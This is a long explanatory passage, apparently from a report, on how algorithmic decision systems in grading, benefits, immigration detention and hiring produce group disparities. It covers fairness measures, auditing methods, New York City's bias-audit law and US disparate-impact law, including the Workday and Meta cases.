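For large classes, Ofqual's model used teachers' rankings of students but not the grades teachers had estimated. It took the school's results in that subject over the previous few years and adjusted them for how well the new students had done in earlier exams. It then gave out the resulting set of grades in order of rank. An outstanding student could miss out on an A* in physics because no earlier student at her school had got one.

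Past results are a poor guide for a very small class, so Ofqual used teachers' estimates alone for classes of about five students or fewer, and combined them with past results for classes of up to about 15. Teachers' estimates were generally generous, so students in small classes benefited more, and small classes were more common in private schools. The rule had a sound statistical reason and did not refer to wealth.

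Ofqual published the A-level results, which decide most university places, on 13 August. The model had lowered 39.1% of teachers' estimates, mostly by one grade. Compared with 2019, the share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points in private schools, 2 points in comprehensives and 0.3 points in sixth-form and further education colleges. The share of students with a C or better was below teachers' estimates by 10.4 points among the poorest students and 8.3 points among the best-off.

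Ofqual found no evidence that the process had introduced bias against students with protected characteristics. The clearest disadvantages were linked to school type, class size and poverty, none of which British equality law protects. Protests ended the scheme before any court could rule on it. On 17 August the government and Ofqual gave students the higher of their teachers' estimate and the model's grade.

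### The case for government priorities

A government benefits office with the budget to check only 5% of claims should catch more fraud by checking the riskiest ones than by checking claims at random. The budget then determines how risky a claim must be to get checked. If the least risky claim the office checks has a 0.05 probability of fraud, it is acting as though one missed fraud were as bad as 19 false alarms, whether or not anyone intended that.

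A limited budget explains how many people an office checks, but it doesn't explain which facts count against them. The Dutch authority could have checked the same number of families without knowing anyone's nationality. In immigration, a shortage of money would give an agency reason to release people who were unlikely to flee or cause harm, since detention costs $208 per person per night, or more than $3 billion a year, according to Evans and Koulish.

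A common rule can also protect people from the whims of individual officials. This was a serious argument for England's model, since some teachers had been much more generous than others. Once teachers' estimates counted, the share of A and A* grades rose from about 25% in 2019 to about 38%, which disadvantaged students from other years who were competing for the same places. But the model was consistent only in reproducing each school's past results, so two equally good students could get different grades because their schools' earlier results differed.

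The detention tool did less to make decisions consistent. It made no recommendation in about 22% of cases, leaving them to supervisors, and field offices kept their own practices. For instance, some detained everyone arrested for drunk driving, while others set a standard bond of $25,000. In 2015 the department's inspector general called the tool "not effective in determining which aliens to release", according to The Daily Beast's *Is ICE’s ‘Risk Tool’ Sentencing Innocents to COVID-19 Death?*. Removing the release option made the tool's advice more uniform, but only by treating people with very different risks alike.

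The strongest argument is that elected governments are entitled to set priorities. Voters may want stricter immigration enforcement or tougher checks on benefits, and a designer who quietly reduced the weight given to those goals would be overruling the voters. For the same reason, a government that uses this argument should be open about its priority. England's education secretary gave his instruction publicly, and the public could blame him for the result. In the Dutch case, a parliamentary report found that the authorities had withheld information from parliament or misled it, so it is hard to call the use of the citizenship field a democratic choice.

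ICE openly gave the executive order as its reason for the 2017 change, but withheld the individual scores from detainees and the immigration judges who reviewed their detention. Evans and Koulish object that supervisors saw a flight risk rated "high" when the points behind it might reflect only a date of entry that the administration had prioritized. They argue that this also made the detention unconstitutional, because the Supreme Court has accepted immigration detention when it rests on danger or flight risk. In the New York case, the government denied that it had a no-release policy, rather than arguing that voters had chosen one. It conceded that such a policy would be inconsistent with immigration law, at least without a formal rule-making process open to public comment.

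The cost formula also can't be used to decide whether a government may use nationality. If foreign applicants did make more false claims, including their nationality would improve p and catch more fraud at the same cost. Corbett-Davies and colleagues' best rule uses every visible characteristic that helps prediction, including race. An objection to the Dutch citizenship field can therefore rest on the principle that an honest family should not face more suspicion because of what other people of its nationality have done. It should not depend on showing that the field predicted badly.

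## Measure the disparity and trace it to the objective

An investigator can see from a model's code that foreign citizenship raises a family's risk score, but not how many families this affects or how wide the gap between groups would be without that field. To find out, the investigator has to compare results between groups and then rerun the system with one part changed. How much of this the investigator can do depends on their access.

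| What the investigator can use | What it allows |
| --- | --- |
| Training data, code and past decisions | All the measures below, plus retraining with another target, other weights or other features |
| Past scores and decisions, with each person's group | Selection rates at any threshold, and error rates if someone recorded the outcomes |
| A test version that accepts invented cases | Changing one fact about a person to see whether the result changes |
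| Only what any member of the public can use | Matched applications, ads, paired accounts and access requests |

The records should cover everyone who applied, including those who gave up halfway. Even complete records leave out people who never heard of the job. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, warn that a model can meet a fairness criterion among the people it scores even if the process that selected them was unfair. If a platform shows a vacancy mostly to men and few women apply, the model may still recommend the same share of the women as of the men.

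### Three measures of a gap

Suppose a company takes on 400 trainees, 200 from group A and 200 from group B, and keeps them all for a year. It then runs their original application forms through a screening model that it trained on earlier intakes. The model would have recommended 60 people from group A and 36 from group B.

The selection-rate ratio is one group's rate of favourable decisions divided by the rate of the most favoured group. Here the rates are 30% and 18%, so the ratio is 0.6.

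Chance alone produces some gaps, so investigators usually divide the gap by the size of a typical chance gap. The result is z:

z = (0.30 − 0.18) / √(0.24 × 0.76 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 2.8

where 0.24 is the selection rate for all 400 trainees together. If both groups really had the same chance of selection, a gap this wide would turn up about once in 200 such tests. By convention, anything beyond about 2 is unlikely to be luck. The exact size of the ratio is less certain, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.42 to 0.86.

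d'Alessandro, O'Neil and LaGatta (2019), in *Conscientious Classification*, describe a measure that also allows for the number of places. It divides the gap by the largest gap possible. If all 96 recommendations had gone to group A, the rates would have been 48% and zero, so the actual gap of 12 points is a quarter of the maximum.

Error rates compare the model's decisions with actual outcomes. The false negative rate is the share of suitable people the model rejects, and the false positive rate is the share of unsuitable people it recommends. In a fraud system, "positive" means suspected, so the false positive rate is the share of honest people the system flags. An error-rate gap is the difference between two groups in one of these rates.

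This company knows the outcome for everyone only because it accepted everyone. Courts don't know what the defendants they detain would have done if released. Mitchell and colleagues describe one convenient assumption, that if judges never released a certain kind of defendant, all such defendants would have committed crimes if released. They think this assumption is unlikely to hold.

Calibration, as before, means that a given score goes with the same average recorded outcome in each group.

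### Why the measures conflict

These measures cannot all be equal if the groups' base rates differ, that is, if a larger share of one group is suitable. In this second example, half of group A is suitable but only a quarter of group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suitable people | 100 of 200 | 50 of 200 |
| People recommended | 100 | 50 |
| Recommended people who are suitable | 80 | 40 |
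| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 6.7% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 25% |

A recommendation is right 80% of the time in both groups, and the model misses the same share of suitable people in each. But the false positive rate in group A is three times as high, and the selection-rate ratio is 0.5. No adjustment can remove every difference. Let p be the share of a group who are suitable, t the share of suitable people the model recommends, and v the share of its recommendations that are right. The false positive rate is then

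p/(1 − p) × t × (1 − v)/v

If t and v are the same in both groups and the model makes any wrong recommendations, the false positive rate must be higher in the group with the larger p. The same conflict arises with calibrated scores. Perfect predictions would make both groups' error rates zero, but their selection rates would still differ.

An investigator therefore has to choose which gap matters for the decision at hand, preferably before seeing the results. Error rates also count every mistake equally, however much harm it does. Mitchell and colleagues point out that refusing someone a loan for education probably changes their life more than refusing a similar sum for a holiday home. If one group mostly borrows for education, its members can be harmed more than others even when error rates are equal.

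### The four-fifths guideline

The American rule of thumb comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of "adverse impact". The trainee model's ratio is 0.6, well below the 0.8 threshold.

The EEOC has called this "merely a rule of thumb", as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues note in *Auditing the Audits* (2025), and the rule is not the legal standard for discrimination. The EEOC could not have made it binding, because Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination, lets the agency issue binding rules only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting (EEOC, 2026).

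The ratio of selection rates is unreliable in small samples. If an employer picks 4 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio is 0.75, which fails the four-fifths threshold, but picking one more woman would have closed the gap. In large samples, a real gap can pass the threshold. With 10,000 people in each group and selection rates of 50% and 42%, the ratio is 0.84, even though the gap is more than 11 standard errors from zero.

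The result also depends on whether the investigator compares approval rates or refusal rates. If a bank approves 96% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio of approval rates is 0.94. But the bank refuses 4% of the first group and 10% of the second, so the second group's refusal rate is two and a half times as high.

Averages can also hide failures. At pymetrics, the overall ratio for Black applicants was 0.9, but the ratio for many individual positions was below 0.8. Most applicants also go through several stages, and the ratios multiply. If three stages each have a ratio of 0.85, every stage passes, but the combined ratio is about 0.61.

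The guideline may not survive much longer as federal policy. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Uniform Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. The federal personnel office, OPM (2026), then removed references to them from its own regulations, effective 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026). The law firm Ogletree (2026) reported that the EEOC aimed to rescind its interpretive part of the guidelines in November 2026, with effect from January 2027. The proposal has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. An investigator can calculate the ratio either way, but should not present 0.8 as conclusive.

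### When error rates certify a bad target

In one version of the example with 400 trainees, the model's target was punctuality, which it predicted perfectly. It recommended exactly the people who were rarely late, 60 in group A and 36 in group B.

The company also had assessors grade everyone's work without seeing names, and 60 trainees in each group did good work. In group A they were the same 60 people. In group B they were the 36 punctual trainees and another 24 who often arrived late.

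| Outcome used for the check | Good trainees rejected in group A | Good trainees rejected in group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Punctuality | 0 of 60 | 0 of 36 |
| Graded work | 0 of 60 | 24 of 60 |

The model has no errors and perfect calibration when it is checked against punctuality. The groups' base rates of punctuality, 30% and 18%, even explain the ratio of 0.6, so an auditor could honestly report that the model only reflects a real difference between the groups. But when the model is checked against how well people do the work, the groups have identical base rates, and the model rejects 40% of the good workers in group B. Error rates are therefore of little use until the target has passed the fixed-score test or a similar one.

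Statistical controls can mislead in the same way. d'Alessandro and colleagues describe comparing only people with similar characteristics. A lender may approve men more often than women overall, but equally often among applicants with similar incomes and credit scores. Those differences can fairly explain the gap. But if an auditor compares only trainees who were equally punctual, the gap between groups A and B disappears because the rule uses only punctuality. An auditor who adds a control should have reason to think that it matters for the purpose and does not just repeat the target.

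In *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) tested how much damage biased outcomes do, using five tabular datasets and two sets of medical images. In the training data, they changed some favourable outcomes to unfavourable ones, but only for the disadvantaged group. Overlooking 24 of 60 good workers would correspond to a rate of 0.4. They also removed members of the group, in some runs all of them, and made proxy features stronger or weaker. They then tested the models on unaltered data.

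In one experiment, underrepresentation of the disadvantaged group mattered less than researchers usually assume, and biased outcomes combined with proxy features mattered far more. Checking that a group is well represented in the records, which is often the first thing an organisation offers to do, may therefore miss the bigger problem. The experiment was limited because its test data kept any bias already in the original datasets. One of those datasets covers reoffending, which its compilers could observe only through the justice system's records.

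### Change one thing at a time

An investigator with full access can find out which choice produced a gap by changing one choice at a time and retraining. The first run should keep the original settings, because later comparisons will mean little if it doesn't reproduce the original decisions. Training often involves some randomness, so the ratio can change even when the settings don't. Ceccon and colleagues trained each model ten times from different random starting points and reported the spread.

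| Change | Keep the same | What a smaller gap suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target | Features, people, training method, number selected | The original choice of outcome caused much of the gap |
| Weights | The outcomes the objective combines | The organisation gave too much weight to an outcome on which the group does worse |
| Threshold | The scores | The gap depends on where the organisation drew the line |
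| Features | Target and people | The removed inputs carried the disadvantage |
| Data | Target and features | Missing people or wrong records caused part of the gap |

The investigator retrains the trainee model with the graded work of the earlier intakes as the target and keeps everything else the same. The new model recommends 54 people from group A and 48 from group B, or 27% and 24%. The ratio of B's rate to A's rises from 0.6 to 0.89, and z falls to about 0.7. This suggests that the original objective caused the disparity.

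The new model also selects 102 people where the old one selected 96. The investigator should raise the cut-off until the new model selects 96, then recalculate the ratio. If the model then selects 51 people from one group and 45 from the other, the ratio is 0.88, and the extra places explain hardly any of the improvement.

Chance is harder to rule out, because some of the nine-point narrowing in the gap could be noise. The likely amount of noise depends on how many people gained or lost a recommendation. If 30 people in group A and 36 in group B did, chance would typically move the gap by about 4 points, so a nine-point change is probably real. With twice as many switches, chance would typically move the gap by nearly 6 points, and the investigator would need more trainees to be confident.

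The threshold is the easiest to test because the scores already exist. In the benefits example with 1,000 claimants in each group, a threshold of 0.5 leaves 98% of group A and 90% of group B unflagged, a ratio of 0.92. A threshold of 0.2 leaves 90% and 60% unflagged, a ratio of 0.67. The same accurate scores therefore meet the four-fifths guideline at 0.5 but not at 0.2, so an audit that reports a single ratio should state the threshold actually in use.

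When an objective combines several goals, the investigator needs to train a series of models with different weights. If the company wants both punctuality and good work, for example, the models can put 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% and no weight on punctuality. For each model, the investigator records the ratio and the number of good workers it finds. The results show the company how both would change if it gave punctuality a little less weight.

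Removing one feature can be misleading because others may carry the same information. To measure how much the remaining inputs reveal about people's group, Ceccon and colleagues trained a second model to predict the group from them. The more accurate its predictions, the stronger the proxies. They also removed the inputs most closely related to the group one at a time. An investigator can do the same and track how the selection rates change.

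The choices interact as well. Suppose the trainee model gave these ratios with and without home addresses.

| | With addresses | Without addresses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on punctuality | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Trained on graded work | 0.89 | 0.90 |

In the first row, removing the addresses raises the ratio by 0.10, a quarter of the 0.40 needed for equality. Someone who tested only that row would attribute a quarter of the shortfall to the addresses. In the second row, removing them changes the ratio by almost nothing. The addresses lowered the ratio mainly because the target rewarded short commutes, so an investigator should test the most likely causes in pairs as well as one at a time.

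Retraining does not show that anyone chose punctuality in order to exclude group B, or even knew of the effect. It also does not show that graded work is the right target, since assessors can be biased too, or that the remaining gap is harmless, since with 400 people the confidence interval for the new ratio runs from about 0.64 to 1.24. Whether the company has a good reason to care about lateness cannot be determined from selection rates.

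### Testing from outside

Journalists, campaigners and rejected applicants rarely get the training data. They can still send the system cases and compare what comes back.

Matched applications differ in one respect, such as a name that suggests a man or a woman. The woman who applied twice to iTutorGroup ran the smallest possible version. d'Alessandro and colleagues define the quantity of interest as

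E[A | S = 1, X = x] − E[A | S = 0, X = x]

where A is the decision, S is membership of the group and X is everything else about the applicant. Someone with a test version of the software can calculate this by running each case twice. The exception is an input that already depends on the group, such as an interviewer's mark, which stays the same when the tester changes only S.

From outside it takes many applications. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% level, each group needs about

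7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a difference between rates of 30% and 18% takes about 195 applications per group, but detecting one between 10% and 8% takes about 3,200. Names can also suggest class or age, and an employer may notice near-identical applications.

This method can miss a bad target. A punctuality model will give the same result for two applicants with the same address and different ethnicities, however much the target harms people who live far away. A test of the objective needs pairs that differ in something the target rewards. Comparing applications with equal qualifications and different addresses would show whether living further away reduces people's chances of an interview. Population figures could then show which groups live further away.

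Auditors can run identical ads, as in the ad-delivery experiments, to see whom a platform chooses to reach. Running the same ad once for clicks and once for reach isolates the effect of the advertiser's chosen objective. The two ads must run at the same time, or a change in rival bids may be mistaken for the platform's preference. By the formula above, telling a 50% female audience from a 55% one takes about 1,560 viewers per ad. With 400 viewers per ad, auditors can reliably detect only gaps of about 10 points or more. Repeat views by the same person add less information than views by new people.

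Paired accounts are a good way to test prices and recommendations. A tester opens two accounts that behave alike except that one compares offers before buying and the other never does. If the second account starts to see higher prices, the seller's software is probably responding to price sensitivity. Six pairs would all differ in the same direction by chance only about 3% of the time, but prices also change with the hour, the device and the location. Some pairs should therefore consist of two accounts that behave identically, to show how much prices vary for other reasons. Invented customers may also behave unlike real members of a protected group, and a company may detect and block them.

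Where the law gives people a right to their own data, many customers of one company can request their records and pool them. The records may contain real scores and inputs, which outsiders cannot get by the other methods. But volunteers are a poor basis for estimating rates, because some groups of customers may be more likely to volunteer than others. Suppose a lender refuses 30% of customers in both group A and group B. If 10% of refused customers in group B volunteer, but only 5% of all other customers do, the pooled records will show refusal rates of 30% for group A and 46% for group B.

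They are a better basis for recovering a formula, because the company scored everyone with the same one. If a score is the sum of 20 weighted inputs and a constant, data from 21 sufficiently different people is enough to work out every weight. Real formulas are usually more complicated, and companies may round the scores or leave out inputs, so a project will probably need data from far more people.

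### When nobody recorded the group

All these comparisons require data on who belongs to which group. d'Alessandro and colleagues call this a paradox, because an organisation that does not know people's race is less likely to treat them differently because of it, but also less able to notice a disparity.

If some people's group is missing, an investigator can calculate the best and worst cases. Gerchick and colleagues do this by supposing that all x people with missing data belong to the same group. If that group has n known applicants, of whom s were successful, its selection rate lies between

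s/(n + x) and (s + x)/(n + x)

Suppose the trainee model also scored 40 people who did not state their group. Group B's rate could then be anywhere from 15% to 31.7%, and its ratio to group A's 30% anywhere from 0.5 to 1.06. If we know that the model recommended 10 of the 40 and that everyone belongs to one of the two groups, the ratio must lie between 0.47 and 0.84. That range still includes 0.8, so a small amount of missing data can leave open whether a system passes the four-fifths guideline, even when the decisions are known.

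The alternative is to infer each person's group, for example from their surname and neighbourhood. Random mistakes in this inference make a gap between groups look smaller. With two equal-sized groups and true rates of 30% and 18%, a method that is right 70% of the time gives apparent rates of 26.4% and 21.6%. The ratio rises from 0.6 to 0.82, so the system seems to pass the four-fifths test.

Errors that are correlated with the decision can do the opposite. Suppose the method correctly identifies only the half of group B who live in certain districts and counts the other half as group A. If the model recommends 10% of the first half and 26% of the second, the apparent rates are 10% for group B and 28.7% for group A, a ratio of 0.35. To detect such errors, an investigator can ask a random sample of people for their actual group and compare the answers with the guesses, separately for those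 selected and those rejected.

Official American data are becoming scarcer. Private employers with at least 100 workers have had to report their staff's race and sex to the EEOC. In July 2026 the agency voted to propose ending these reports, according to Paretti, Gokturk and Goldstein (2026). NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) says the agency then voted 2–1 to end them. The reports covered employees rather than applicants, so selection rates could not be calculated from them. A separate EEOC proposal matters more for selection rates because, according to Ogletree, it would end the duty to keep records that allow analysis of selection procedures by race, sex and ethnicity.

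### New York City's compulsory audits

New York City has tried to make employers do some of this measuring. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain automated hiring and promotion tools unless the tools have been audited for bias in the past year, information about the result is public, and candidates have been notified. Enforcement began in July 2023.

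The audit must report selection-rate ratios by race and sex. It need not cover age or disability, state what the tool predicts or reach any particular ratio. For tools that give scores, it compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which can miss disparities in who gets interviewed. If half of each group scores above the median, the ratio is 1, even if the employer interviews only the top tenth and that tenth includes three times as many people from one group as from the other.

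Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits, published in 44 reports by early November 2024. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. A missing audit does not prove a violation, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their tool. Wright and colleagues named this problem in *Null Compliance* (2024).

Just over half of the 116 audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8, always in a comparison that involved race. But 83% of the audits lacked race or sex data for some applicants. In the audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing this data, 28% of the ratios were below 0.8 if those applicants resembled the others in race and sex, and 70% could have been below 0.8 in the worst case.

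Some audits had little connection with the employer that posted them. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers, who may use different thresholds, and permits "test data" where real records are too few. In one audit, the applicants' scores came from a random number function. Random scores don't show how the tool scores applicants, so a tool with a badly chosen target would easily pass such an audit.

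The city has done little to catch these problems. The New York State Comptroller called its enforcement "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one instance of non-compliance, while state auditors examined the same set and found at least 17 potential violations. The auditors also placed test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of those about hiring tools never reached the right department.

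Six months earlier, the department's commissioner had told the city council that her agency was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination, had received no new resources for the task and had seen few complaints (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The low number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance, because most test calls were misrouted and rejected applicants can seldom tell what a tool did.

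The city accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. It promised to handle complaints better and review published audits more closely, but declined to create a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, a consultancy that carries out such audits.

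## Apply United States anti-discrimination law

Someone who loses a job, a flat or a loan because of an algorithm's badly chosen objective has to bring a claim of disparate treatment or disparate impact under a statute that covers that kind of decision, because no American statute forbids the bad objective itself. Disparate treatment is the first claim to consider because an employer that intended to discriminate has hardly any defence.

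### When the choice of a target counts as intent

Intent is easy to show when a system uses the protected characteristic itself, as iTutorGroup's software allegedly did with age and sex. Such a system can be unlawful even if its designer dislikes no one and its predictions are accurate. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), a city department required female employees to pay about 15% more than men into its pension fund because women live longer on average. Although the figures were sound, the Supreme Court found a breach of Title VII, because that law protects individuals and many women die sooner than the average man.

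A neutral target is harder to challenge. In *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993), a 62-year-old man said his employer had fired him a few weeks before his pension would have vested. Vesting depended on years of service, which tend to rise with age, but the Court treated the two as distinct. A company that fires people to save on pensions does not, for that reason alone, discriminate by age. The Court left room for a claim against an employer that singles out people by pension status because it assumes they are old. By the same reasoning, an employer may choose punctuality as a target because it dislikes lateness, but not because it expects that target to keep out people from immigrant districts.

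Knowing that a rule will disadvantage a group does not by itself make adopting it intentional discrimination. Massachusetts once gave veterans absolute preference for civil service jobs, when over 98% of the state's veterans were men. Legislators almost certainly knew this would disadvantage women, but in *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979) the Supreme Court upheld the law because they had acted in spite of that effect, not because of it. *Feeney* was a constitutional case, but the Justice Department's lawyers draw the same distinction for employers. If that distinction applies, a company that learned what Evolv learned about commuting distance and race, and kept the factor only because it predicted turnover, did not discriminate intentionally.

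Knowledge of an unequal effect can still help prove intent when other evidence also supports it. For example, a team might have tested two targets, found them equally useful and picked the one that excluded more women. The Federal Trade Commission's *Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims* (August 2026) relies on this kind of proof. It argues that judges have decades of experience seeing through neutral excuses, so the law can catch hidden discrimination without a separate claim about effects.

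That may be true of hidden intent, but the car-lead team that Passi and Barocas observed settled on a credit score of 500 because of business wisdom and missing data. A judge who read all the team's emails would probably have found no view about race. Disparate impact is the only claim likely to succeed against a target chosen this way.

### The three steps of disparate impact

The Supreme Court established this claim in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required workers to have a high school education or pass a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither had much to do with job performance. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that Title VII also covers the consequences of employment practices. Congress added the claim to the statute in 1991.

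The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the opinion that condemned the Uniform Guidelines, sets out the order in which a court proceeds.

1. The plaintiff demonstrates that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer demonstrates that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
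3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity.

Other statutes vary the steps.

| Statute | Basis for the claim | What the defendant must show | Does an alternative matter? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Title VII (jobs) | *Griggs*, then the 1991 amendment | Job-relatedness and business necessity | Yes |
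| Age Discrimination in Employment Act (workers aged 40 and over) | *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005) | A reasonable factor other than age | No |
| Fair Housing Act (homes and mortgages) | *Inclusive Communities* (2015) | A valid interest | Yes |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act (all credit) | Regulation B, until July 2026 | A legitimate business need | Yes |

Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, an employer may not use a criterion that screens out a person with a disability unless the criterion is job-related and consistent with business necessity. One rejected applicant can bring this claim without statistics about a group.

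At the first step, a plaintiff must identify the practice responsible for a gap in the workforce, not just show that the gap exists. The Supreme Court required this in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), a case about an Alaskan salmon cannery whose cannery workers were mostly non-White and whose other staff were mostly White. With an algorithm, a plaintiff could name the choice of target. Title VII also lets a court treat the whole decision process as one practice if its parts cannot be separated for analysis. Retraining a model with only the target changed, as in the trainee example, is good evidence because it ties the gap to a single choice.

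However, the Office of Legal Counsel wants plaintiffs to identify the practice and give facts showing causation in their first complaint, before they have any right to see the code. An applicant who knows only that she was turned down may not get far enough in the lawsuit to run the experiment.

Defendants also argue that a disparity has an outside cause. The FTC quotes Justice Clarence Thomas's objection that supporters of disparate-impact claims blame an institution for differences that exist outside it. A punctuality model seems to fit his description, since the employer did not decide where people live or how the buses run. But Duke Power did not run the segregated schools that had left Black workers with fewer diplomas, and the Court still held it responsible for adopting a requirement that turned this disadvantage into lost jobs without helping the company find better workers.

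### Does a good prediction justify the aim?

Barocas and Selbst doubted that the second step would do much to restrain a designer's choice of target. Courts and the EEOC's guidelines let an employer justify a selection method by showing that it predicts job performance. Machine learning searches for whatever predicts the target, so once a court accepts the target as job-related, almost any accurate model should pass, even if it is accurate because past prejudice shaped the outcomes. Barocas and Selbst allowed that a target with no bearing on the job would fail, but punctuality, sales and length of service all have some bearing on most jobs.

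The federal housing department, HUD, nearly wrote this reasoning into a regulation. Xiang explains in *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias* that a 2019 proposal would have let a landlord or lender defeat a claim at the outset by showing that the model's inputs were not close proxies for a protected characteristic and that the model predicted credit risk or some "similar valid objective". Xiang notes that the second condition was trivial to meet, because the proposal set no minimum accuracy. The proposal also gave nobody a reason to ask whether a different valid objective would have done less harm. HUD dropped the passage from the final rule in 2020, saying it was too early to address algorithms directly.

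The Supreme Court has questioned what a target measures at least once, in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975). A paper mill defended its employment tests with a study showing that employees' scores correlated with their supervisors' rankings, which served as the equivalent of a target variable. The Court found the study inadequate, partly because nobody could tell what the supervisors had been ranking. The Uniform Guidelines later told employers to examine measures of job performance for anything that would unfairly alter a group's scores, which is close to asking whether the target works equally well for each group. This instruction is part of the validation rules that the Office of Legal Counsel now calls unlawful.

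Kleinberg and colleagues use the third step to answer the doubt. They imagine a property company whose software picks sales staff by predicted first-year sales, which disadvantages women. When experts retrain the software to predict sales over two years, the disparity disappears and total sales hardly change, so the company would struggle to defend its original choice.

Their answer depends on what "equally effective" means. Suppose the recruits chosen by the first-year model would sell $10 million in their first year, and those chosen by the two-year model $9.9 million. If the company's aim is a productive sales team, the models are about equally effective and the two-year model is fairer. But the two-year model costs the company $100,000 if its aim is first-year revenue. The Office of Legal Counsel requires an alternative to serve the employer's goals "just as well", counting cost and other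 burdens, so the company would probably win under that standard. A defendant can always describe its aim so narrowly that only its own target achieves it, and the case may depend on how narrow a description the court accepts.

To limit this, *Applying Old Rules to New Tools* proposes that courts restrict which aims count, by judging an algorithm on whether it rests on the essential and important functions of the job. A delivery company could then defend selecting for punctuality more easily than a company whose staff write reports at home.

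*Incomprehensible Discrimination*, an article built around an imaginary lawsuit over police hiring, proposes requiring employers to explain why their models' predictions correlate with good performance. The employer in that lawsuit chooses a single performance index as its target, largely because the index is clearly defined and easy to extract from the files. Requiring an explanation would help against strange correlations, such as one between snack preferences and performance. It would help less with a target like punctuality, because an employer can easily explain why people with long commutes arrive late.

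The Office of Legal Counsel, by contrast, treats selection procedures as presumptively job-related, so that only irrational or arbitrary ones can lead to liability. Few companies would spend money on software that predicts something of no use to them, so hardly any prediction target would fail this test. This reading is hard to reconcile with a statute that requires the employer to demonstrate job-relatedness. The Office's examples of presumptively valid requirements include aptitude tests and high-school graduation, much like the requirements Duke Power failed to defend in *Griggs*. The Office distinguishes *Griggs* on the ground that it involved a serious risk of deliberate discrimination, since the company had introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect.

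### Workday, Meta, SafeRent and Earnest

Courts have had few chances to apply these laws to an algorithm's objective. The case that has gone furthest, *Mobley v. Workday*, concerns software that many large employers use to screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued in 2023 after more than 100 unsuccessful applications to companies that used it. He and the other plaintiffs say the way the software scores and filters people disadvantages women and Black, older and disabled applicants.

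Workday replied that it was not the employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that it could still be liable as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated to it the task of rejecting or advancing candidates. She rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency and dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. The ruling means that a developer who builds a model for others may be liable for the model's objective even if customers make the final decisions.

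In May 2025 she let the age claim proceed provisionally as a collective action, open to people aged 40 and over who had applied since September 2020. She did not rule on whether the software had discriminated against them. The federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have held that employees can bring disparate-impact claims about age but job applicants cannot. Those decisions do not bind a court in California, but they make the claim less secure.

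Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that on 22 June 2026 Lin mostly refused to throw out the plaintiffs' latest additions. She held that California's discrimination law can apply to people who live and seek jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. She also allowed a claim that the software picks up "proxy indicators" of disability, such as gaps in employment history. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the right procedure to add it.

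Workday denies the allegations and says its technology considers only job qualifications, not race, age or disability. That would be a good answer to a claim of disparate treatment, but it is a weaker answer to a claim of disparate impact, because a gap in someone's work history can look like a lack of experience when it was caused by an illness. No court has yet ruled on what the models predict or whether the prediction is job-related.

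In the 2026 suit over Meta's layoffs, employees say that the company used discriminatory AI tools to choose whom to dismiss, and that it targeted them because they had disabilities or had taken medical or family leave. If a tool ranked staff by recent output, months of leave would look like poor performance. In July Judge William Orrick declined to stop Meta from finalising the dismissals of 26 people, observing that "they were not in the rooms where it happened" (Reuters' *Meta lawsuit highlights issues on discriminatory AI tools* (2026)). He ruled only on emergency relief and left open whether the tools discriminated.

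The employees had also agreed to arbitration, a private procedure that prevents them from suing as a class or putting the case to a jury. Reuters reports that a majority of American workers have signed such agreements. Because arbitration is confidential, a worker who proves that a system is discriminatory may be unable to share the evidence with others. This is a serious limit on Kleinberg and colleagues' hope that algorithms will make discrimination easier to prove.

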